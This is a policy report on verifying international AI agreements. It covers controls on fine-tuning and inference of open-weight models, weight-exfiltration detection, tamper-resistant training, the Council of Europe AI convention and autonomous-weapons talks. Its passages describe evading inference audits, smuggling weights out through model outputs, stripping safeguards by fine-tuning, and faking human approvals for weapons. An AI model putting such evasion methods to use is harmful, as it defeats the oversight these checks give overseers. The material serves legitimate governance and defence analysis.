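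Compute thresholds don't help much either. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word). By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens would take about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations (FLOP). The MIRI draft would allow about 500 times as much further training on an older model. A treaty on fine-tuning would therefore need rules about the data or the resulting model, as well as the amount of computation.

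Online learning, in which a developer regularly updates a model while people use it, makes approved models harder to identify. Inspectors can recognise an approved model by a fingerprint of its weights, but every update changes the fingerprint. If a developer updates its model daily, inspectors would have to approve a new version every day or approve the updating process itself, with limits on the data and regular tests of the updated model.

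Protecting the model itself requires control over every copy, and Moonshot gave up that control when it published the weights. For future models, Harack and colleagues suggest either keeping all copies in a few guarded places or building models that resist harmful fine-tuning.

### Keeping copies in guarded places

The developer would keep the model at a few sites, each either cut off from outside networks or fitted with equipment that records everything going in or out. It could give a copy to another institution that accepted the same controls. All later fine-tuning would then happen on hardware that inspectors could check.

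A developer can't completely isolate a model that serves the public, because its answers have to leave the data centre. An attacker who controls a server could try to smuggle out the weights inside those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to limit how much can leak unnoticed, by comparing the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. For a 1-terabyte model in a data centre that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, the paper estimates that this would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200.

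That delay could remove much of the reason to steal the model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that UK AISI has put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. After 200 days, a thief might therefore have a model little better than those anyone can download. But the method doesn't protect against a disloyal employee or a stolen backup, and one theft is enough to end control over the model.

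Guarded models also leave foreign users open to cut-offs like the American suspension of June 2026.

### Making models that resist harmful changes

A developer could publish a model that is very hard to fine-tune for harmful uses, instead of guarding the weights. Harack and colleagues set a high standard for this: harmful fine-tuning should take about as much compute as training a model of similar size from scratch.

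In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published an early attempt called TAR, a method that trains a finished model to keep its safeguards under simulated tampering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers found TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models worse at unrelated tasks. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step is one update of the weights), or fewer, could consistently undo the methods available at the time.

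O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning dangerous material, whereas methods like TAR try to suppress what a model has already learned. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Software flagged training documents that contained at least two terms related to biological threats. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

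The filtered models did about as well on general knowledge as an unfiltered one. On biology questions that serve as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, they scored no better than chance in the harder of two formats. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted this training, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards.

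This is a big improvement, but it is far from the standard that Harack and colleagues set, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the tokens used in the models' original training. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied with a question. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful material, helped with this, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or together, withstood a combination of attacks. They also added deliberately false biology texts to the training data, which brought no clear benefit.

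More recent work supports the case for filtering early. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that current safeguards make open-weight models safer but do not remove the harmful knowledge from their original training. *TamperBench* (2026) warns that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so testing only the original model may overstate their strength. If a treaty required tests before publication, inspectors should therefore test modified versions too.

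Moonshot used a form of filtering for K3.1 Pro, removing material on hacking from the later stages of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the released model solved 81.0% of the problems in a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Filtering thus doubled the share of problems the model fails, but the model is still good at hacking and better at it than its predecessor.

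The comparison measures the model as Moonshot released it, and gives little evidence of what fine-tuning could restore. Knowledge from earlier stages of training may remain. Hacking also depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering is probably more useful against specialised knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, than against skills that overlap with ordinary work.

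Strong resistance to fine-tuning would also have disadvantages. Testers often fine-tune a model to find out what it is capable of, so they could miss dangerous abilities in a model that nobody can fine-tune. Users who discovered a hazard in such a model couldn't train it away. Harack and colleagues suggest that a model might resist changes only on a few dangerous topics, but don't know whether this is possible.

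### Rules on what models may do

States could also regulate inference, the running of a finished model. Harack and colleagues list several possible rules for data centres.

| Rule | What inspectors need to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved models may run | The fingerprint of each model on the hardware | Harmless modified versions need approval too |
| Each user gets a limited amount of compute | How much each verified user has used | One user can hide behind several accounts |
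| Certain topics are forbidden | The content of requests and answers | Harmful and harmless requests can look the same |
| Only named users may use sensitive abilities | Who sent each request | A named user can pass on the results |

A limit on compute per user makes sense because many models give better answers when they run for longer on a problem. The limit could leave everyday use unaffected while preventing a single user from running a model on one problem for weeks.

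The rule on approved models offers some control even over open weights. If inspected data centres run only models with known fingerprints, a dangerous modified copy of K3.1 Pro can run only outside them. But people often modify open-weight models for harmless reasons, such as teaching them a company's vocabulary, and each modified version has a new fingerprint. Harack and colleagues doubt that a strict ban on unknown models would be practical. Automatically approving small changes by registered companies would be less disruptive, but a small change can also remove a safeguard.

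### Plan, transcript and proof

Suppose a state promises that a data centre will run one approved model and that only 200 named organisations will use it to search for software flaws. Harack and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that would help the state show it is keeping this promise.

The **inference plan** states in advance what the data centre will do. It contains the model's fingerprint, a list of the hardware, the permitted topics, the limits on computation and the rules for each group of users. Inspectors check the plan against the treaty, in a neutral data centre if the plan contains secrets. The hardware could stay locked until they sign the plan.

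At a minimum, the **inference transcript** records the model's fingerprint, the request, the answer, and details such as the time and the user.

The **proof of inference** shows that the transcript is true, meaning that the declared model produced this answer to this request. Confidential computing could supply this proof quickly, but only if the verifier trusts the chip. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle give mathematical certainty without revealing the data, but this method is still extremely slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that, for a model with 13 billion parameters, proving a single answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation. The verifier can also run the model again on the same request and compare the results.

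Since checking every answer would be expensive, Harack and colleagues suggest random checks in a fixed order:

1. The data centre stores every transcript and immediately publishes a cryptographic commitment to each one.
2. The verifier picks a random sample of the commitments.
3. The neutral data centre compares the transcripts with the commitments, reruns the model and checks the answers against the plan.

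If the data centre makes its commitments before the verifier chooses which requests to sample, every violation has the same chance of being in the sample. Otherwise, the operator could follow the rules on the sampled requests and break them on the rest.

Checking a random sample of requests takes far less computing than checking all of them. Suppose a data centre handles 10 million requests a day and breaks the rules in one out of every 1,000. By the same arithmetic as for missing chips, 3,000 random checks, covering only 0.03% of the requests, give a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Karvonen and colleagues report that a model can check a finished answer three to five times faster than it can write one, because it processes all the tokens at once. Checking every answer would therefore add roughly 20% to 33% to the computing required, while checking only the sample would add almost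 nothing.

An operator could still leave forbidden requests out of the records, so verifiers would also need the network devices that fingerprint a data centre's traffic.

### When the same model gives different answers

The same model often gives slightly different answers to the same request. Chips round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. That order depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large model received the same request 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and produced 80 different answers. A verifier who reran a model and demanded an exact match would therefore often accuse honest operators.

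Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how large the differences are. A model normally picks each token partly at random. If both sides use the same random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random numbers, almost all of the freedom disappears. For each candidate token *i*, the computer calculates

*z<sub>i</sub>* = *l<sub>i</sub>* + *T* × *g<sub>i</sub>*

where *l<sub>i</sub>* is the model's own score for the token, *g<sub>i</sub>* is a random number from the shared seed, and *T* sets how much the randomness counts. The token with the highest *z* wins. The verifier repeats the calculation and subtracts the *z* of the operator's token from the highest *z* it finds. If they chose the same token, the difference is zero.

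For example, suppose the verifier gets 4.10 for "river" and 4.09 for "stream". An honest operator might choose "stream" because of rounding, a difference of only 0.01. A choice with a *z* of 2.10 would be much more suspicious. Because one odd choice is weak evidence, the verifier averages over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. When an operator secretly used a compressed version of the model, which is cheaper to run, the method detected it almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. If the operator also recorded a summary of the model's internal calculations, two tokens were enough to detect the compressed version. But such a summary shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that it wrote it.

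The method worked less well when the two sides used different hardware. For the 30-billion-parameter model, differences between two types of Nvidia chip were large enough to hide the smallest changes in the settings. With matching hardware and software, the method detected those changes too. A treaty could therefore require the inference plan to name the chips and software, and the neutral data centre would need to use the same ones.

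K3.1 Pro would be a harder test. It is more than 90 times as large, and like the 30-billion-parameter model it uses only some of its parameters for each token. In models of this type, other users' requests can affect which parts handle a token, which adds to the differences. The experiments also tested for compression, wrong settings and software errors, whereas harmful fine-tuning would matter more for a treaty.

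Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address a patient cheat who stays within the normal range of differences by adding up weak evidence from many answers. For illustration, suppose that 2% of an honest server's answers fail to match, and the verifier wants to detect a dishonest server with a 4% mismatch rate. The verifier starts with a score of 1, doubles it after every mismatch and multiplies it by about 0.98 after every match. An honest server's score stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The score of a server with a 4% mismatch rate will typically reach 100 after about 600 answers.

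The guarantee against false alarms is valuable in a treaty, where an unjustified accusation could end the agreement. It holds only if the normal rate of mismatches is the same on the monitored server as on the trusted one where the verifier measured it. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed the method to detect theft of the weights, but a similar running score could help detect a substituted model.

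### Why use is harder to govern than training

Even if inspectors could prove that the declared model gave the declared answer, they might not know whether the answer was acceptable. A hospital's security team and a criminal can use the same words to ask a model to find flaws in the same software, so inspectors would need to know who asked and why. Training runs raise this problem less often, because inspectors can judge the amount of computation or the type of data without knowing the intentions of millions of users.

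Transcripts are also more private than training data, which may contain trade secrets, because they include people's medical questions, legal problems and business plans. Automated checks in a neutral data centre can keep most of this private. But if the software reports a possible violation, somebody may have to read the conversation, and they can't be made to forget it afterwards. Harack and colleagues suggest that such assessors could report only whether the state complied. The assessors might also have to accept a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for some years.

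Random checks are also much less useful when a single violation can do great harm. In the data centre with 10 million requests a day, 3,000 checks are very likely to reveal an operator that breaks the rules 10,000 times. If only one request that day helps someone build a biological weapon, the same checks have a 0.03% chance of including it. Sampling can show that an operator generally follows its plan, but preventing rare catastrophic misuse requires checking every request.

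Checking every request creates a different problem, because most of those flagged will be harmless. Suppose 10 of the 10 million requests a day are dangerous, and a filter catches nine of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 10,000 requests a day, of which nine are dangerous. A company can refuse all 10,000 and accept some complaints, but an international inspectorate could hardly treat each one as a possible treaty breach.

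Rules on inference therefore seem most promising when they cover what the operator does, such as which models it runs and whether its filters are switched on. Inspectors can check these by sampling and leave judgements about individual users to the company and its government.

### Should companies be free to publish weights?

None of these checks cover a copy on private hardware, so the main decision for a treaty is whether a company may publish the weights at all. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

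Open weights have substantial benefits. Any company with servers can offer the model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Users can adapt the model and keep their data in their own country. Airbnb, for example, uses a Chinese open-weight model for customer service through American providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Moonshot argues that open weights help more organisations find and fix flaws in their own software. Independent researchers can study the model closely, and users who have a copy can keep running it if access is cut off.

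The main argument for control is that publication is irreversible. UK AISI warns that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reported. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times. But K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and Moonshot can't update other people's copies.

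Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some time. If a closed model can find a flaw months before an open one can, its users may repair the flaw first. This argument is fairly convincing for software, which companies can update, but much weaker for biological weapons, because a few months would not be enough to produce and distribute a vaccine against every possible threat.

Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative, so it permits more capable releases whenever closed models improve. A treaty would do better to set fixed limits on specific dangerous abilities, which negotiators could revise as defences improved.

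Governments can test a model while it is available online but its weights have not yet been released. Moonshot offered both K3 and K3.1 Pro over the internet for less than two weeks before the planned release of their weights. The British and American institutes published their assessment of K3 in that time, but had no authority to delay the release. A treaty could extend the interval to a few months and forbid publication of the weights if the model, or a fine-tuned version of it, exceeded an agreed limit. The Manhattan Institute, which wants more American open models, also supports independent risk evaluations before their release.

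China and the United States are moving in different directions on freely copied models. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on technology for models that meet certain thresholds. These include 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Access over the internet would remain free. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which exceeds the parameter threshold, while the proposal was still open for comment. The final rules will determine whether companies need permission to publish such models.

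Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the White House, by contrast, left American open-weight models out of its voluntary testing scheme in August. It may include them later if they become much more capable. The White House has considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted those models when Reuters reported the plan in November.

An agreement between these two countries would cover most of the strongest open-weight models. But a limit on publication fails everywhere once one capable developer outside the agreement ignores it, whereas a limit on training can still work despite a small violation. The parties would therefore need to include every country whose companies could build such a model, and that group will grow as training becomes cheaper.

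## Regulating use by treaty: the Council of Europe convention and limits on military AI

States can also agree on how people may use AI and have their own regulators and courts check compliance. One such treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, opened it for signature in September 2024. It doesn't cover military AI, on which states have so far produced political statements and a plan for further talks.

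### What the convention requires

The duties are firmest for public bodies. Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), the state must have measures in place so that:

- the city documents the system and how it uses it
- a person whom the city refuses gets enough information to contest the decision
- that person can complain to a competent authority
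- somebody assesses the risks to human rights and keeps monitoring them.

The state must also consider whether some uses of AI are so incompatible with human rights that it should ban or suspend them, but the decision is its own. The convention applies existing rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, to AI and creates no new ones.

The duties become weaker further from public administration.

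| Activity | What the convention requires |
|---|---|
| AI use by public bodies, or by companies acting for them | The state applies the whole convention |
| AI use by other companies | The state must address the risks but chooses how |
| Research and development before release | Mostly exempt, unless tests could interfere with human rights |
| National security | The state may exempt it, but must still respect international law and democratic institutions |
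| National defence | Entirely outside the convention |

A state can apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change that choice at any time. According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, Norway chose direct application and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act.

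For *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) interviewed people involved in the negotiations and found that one of the main disputes was how the rules should apply to companies. The EU wanted the rules to cover companies unless a state opted out. The United States could accept binding rules only on government use, partly because Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position, which largely prevailed.

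The United States and the EU swapped roles over national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, so that countries that disrespect human rights, such as China, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. But EU governments had just insisted on exempting national security from the AI Act, and they gave the European Commission no mandate to include it in the convention. The United States eventually gave way.

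### One ratification in two years

Overheid.nl shows that 20 states and the EU had signed the convention by late October 2026. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reported that the European Parliament had approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

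The convention therefore isn't in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 other members that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Even if four more ratifications arrived before the end of December, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

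Until a state ratifies the convention, its signature only obliges it not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of binding law but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for supporting human rights as soon as they sign, whereas ratification may require a vote in parliament and changes to national law. Ratification would also bring closer the start of a joint follow-up body, whose interpretations could gradually limit how governments regulate AI at home.

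### Checking national oversight

The convention relies on indirect verification, in which outsiders look at a state's own oversight rather than at the AI systems. Each party must appoint at least one independent body with enough power, expertise and money to oversee compliance. Each party must also report on its measures to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all members, within two years of joining and regularly after that. The conference can make recommendations and help to settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

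If the housing system were in Norway, a rejected applicant could complain to a Norwegian authority, which could examine the software and order the city to correct it. The conference would receive a report on how Norway handles such cases but would not need to see the software, so Norway would reveal few secrets.

National oversight suits this kind of rule better than a limit on training, because violations have victims with a reason to complain, while a secret training run may harm nobody until it is too late. If a faulty system wrongly refuses 5,000 people, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of making a formal complaint, the chance of at least one complaint is over 99%.

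People can complain only if they know that an AI system was involved, and a complaint is useful only if the authority handling it is independent. The convention requires this independence, but each government reports on its own compliance. The convention also allows public hearings, where campaigners and journalists could contradict the official account.

The first states to ratify will set the conference's rules and decide how detailed the reports must be. Hoxtell notes that requiring detailed reports would make the convention more effective but might discourage other states from joining. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, could make the reports easier to compare. About 100 people from 30 countries attended a training session on it in June 2025.

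### Is the convention too weak?

Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law thinks the convention's obligations are so broad and so full of caveats that they may be hard to enforce, SecurityWeek reported. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, doubts the convention is especially binding, because states can choose how to treat companies. In Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*, Reiners adds that the security exemption leaves Israel, which signed the convention on the first day, free to use AI to select targets in Gaza.

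The behaviour of companies supports the critics. Hoxtell found that business representatives realised early that the convention would create no direct new duties for them, and their attendance fell considerably after a consolidated draft appeared in July 2023. Campaign groups had more to object to, since they argued that companies cause most of AI's risks to human rights, but governments kept these groups out of the drafting group.

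Defenders reply that a stricter text would have attracted fewer states. When North Macedonia signed the convention in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed its flexibility, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which also uses broad rules, has stayed relevant for more than two decades and spread well beyond Europe.

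The evidence supports the defenders' claim that flexibility helped win signatures, since the United States said it couldn't sign a treaty that regulated companies by default. It doesn't yet show that flexibility helps win ratifications. Only the EU has ratified, and it needed the flexibility least because its own law already goes further. The United States won concessions that weakened the text, but it isn't bound by the treaty because it hasn't ratified, and Hoxtell thinks it is very unlikely to do so under President Trump.

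But it is too early to call the convention a failure. The cybercrime convention needed the same number of ratifications and took more than two and a half years to enter into force. Britain's decision will be a better test, because Britain also wanted flexibility and has no equivalent of the AI Act.

### Two statements about human control

Since the convention excludes defence, states have to address military AI elsewhere. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in similar words. The statement covers only the final decision, so either country can still use AI in the systems that warn of an attack, even though a false warning could mislead the person who decides.

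After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Bessent reported an unwritten promise to keep humans involved in military decisions. This promise is broader but has less authority. Rediff quotes Bessent as telling CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

Bessent's wording is open to interpretation. An army could argue that a drone attack on one vehicle is not a "major" action. A person could be "involved" by choosing every target, or merely by approving a plan and leaving the rest to software.

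Countries without nuclear weapons want a wider commitment. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. They also warned about AI in early warning and communication systems, which the Lima statement doesn't mention. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

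### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons could select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva that November. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted such an agreement soon, but any party could block it because the convention works by consensus, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russian objections to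 the procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, the same report says.

After a night of talks, the parties reached a compromise on 21 November. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate". CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

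| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 | Geneva, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | The United States and China | The United States and China, according to Bessent | 128 states |
| Content | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Humans take part in military decisions | Experts will develop an instrument on autonomous weapons |
| Form | Similar written accounts from both governments | A television interview | A mandate adopted by consensus |
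| New legal limits on weapons | None | None | None |
| Way to check compliance | None | None | None |

Binding law already applies to these weapons. International humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, whatever the weapon. A commander who releases a machine that can't do this may therefore commit a war crime. States have not agreed on a specific rule about how much a person must decide.

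Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity, Anews reports. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate the month before.

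Those states could negotiate elsewhere and decide by majority. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines moved their negotiations outside the same UN framework in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. If these leading military powers also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would put political pressure on them but would not bind them.

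### Why weapons are the hardest case

More political will would not solve the problem of verification. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious effort, rules on AI-enabled weapons would be verifiable only to a limited extent. Rules on data centres are easier to verify, because data centres stay in one place and use chips that inspectors can track.

Earlier arms control dealt with objects that inspectors could count. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed whole classes of missiles, and inspectors could watch them do it. Limits on military AI would be harder to verify, because two drones can look identical even if only one needs a person's approval to attack. The difference may be a few lines of software, which an army could quickly change after an inspection.

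The devices also move. An army can say that the drone an inspector wants to see is at the front, or that the enemy shot it down yesterday. Inspectors could choose devices at random, as they would with chips, but they would need a complete list of armed drones and their locations, which would be extremely valuable to an enemy.

Inspecting a weapon's software would also expose military secrets. If an enemy knew which shapes and heat patterns a drone recognises as a tank, it could disguise its own tanks. A state might accept the small risk that someone inspecting a chatbot learns a trade secret, but the same kind of access to a weapon could lead to defeat in a battle.

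Observers can't avoid these problems by watching how a drone behaves. A person needs at least a few tenths of a second to react, so a drone that fires a hundredth of a second after a target appears must have acted alone. But a programmer can add a three-second pause to make the drone look as if it waited for an operator. Even proof that somebody pressed a button may mean little, because an officer who approves 200 targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each, hardly enough to question the software's choice.

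### Checking a device when its model is installed

One idea that Harack and colleagues discuss is to check "device-model mating", the point at which an encrypted AI model goes onto a particular device. With the tools proposed for data centres, such a check could work like this:

1. The state sends the encrypted model to a neutral data centre, where agreed tests examine how it behaves in simulated attacks. Only the result comes out.
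2. If the model passes, the centre records its fingerprint and signs it.
3. At a depot, inspectors confirm that the device has a secure chip that will run only signed models. The state then installs the model.
4. Whenever the device returns to a depot, inspectors can ask the chip for the fingerprint of the model it is running.

This would let a state prove something about a weapon without revealing its software to a rival. Inspectors would also examine the weapon while it is stationary in a depot, rather than on the battlefield.

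The check proves only that an approved model went onto the device that day. Soldiers could later add a second computer that bypasses the secure chip. They could also leave the device alone and have software on the ground send the approvals that a person should send. Each approval would be valid, and the device could not detect that software had sent it. Simulated tests may also miss how a model behaves in smoke, in bad weather or against an enemy who tries to confuse it.

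Frequent updates would greatly increase the work. If an army updates its drones every week and each check takes ten minutes, 10,000 drones would require more than 40 full-time inspectors. A million drones, fewer than Ukraine now produces in a year, would require more than 4,000. In wartime the army would probably refuse to wait for the inspectors, since it might need a new model to counter a new kind of jamming.

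The method seems more realistic for a few large, expensive systems, such as uncrewed warships, than for cheap drones. Even then, it would cover only the systems a state had declared.

### Is a promise worth having if nobody can check it?

States have a mixed record of complying with weapons treaties that lack verification. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. But in 1995, parties to the UN convention now under discussion in Geneva banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. That ban has no inspectors either, and states seem to have largely kept it. The ban was easier to keep because such lasers had limited military value and few armies had invested in them.

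An unverifiable promise is therefore most credible when a state has little to gain by breaking it. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons comes fairly close to meeting this condition, since few leaders want a computer to start a nuclear war. A state could still be tempted to automate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed its leaders, although a few officers reportedly still had to act. A state that feared such an attack today might want to automate more. Officials who oppose this can cite the Lima statement as a public commitment.

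Promises about ordinary weapons are much harder to keep. An enemy can stop a drone that needs human approval from attacking by jamming its radio link, but a drone that can attack on its own keeps fighting. A state that kept the broad promise reported from Shenzhen could lose to one that broke it, and neither could prove what the other was doing. Commanders would have a strong reason to interpret "involved" as loosely as possible.

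The promise can still influence armies in peacetime, when they write their manuals and order equipment. If the rules require an approval step, manufacturers will build one in, and an engineer told to remove it will know that something is wrong and may tell the press. War also produces evidence, because thousands of drones crash or are captured, and their software may show whether they could attack on their own. The army that flew them can reply that its enemy tampered with them.

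The experts in Geneva could improve the odds by choosing rules whose violation can be detected. A limit on where or for how long an autonomous weapon may operate is easier to observe than whether a person made each decision. States could also keep a sealed record of who approved each attack and when, and publish a cryptographic commitment to it at the time so that they couldn't change it later. If a strike killed civilians, they would open only the record of that strike. The record couldn't prove that the officer had thought about the decision, but a state that refused to open it would find it harder to claim that a human had been in control.
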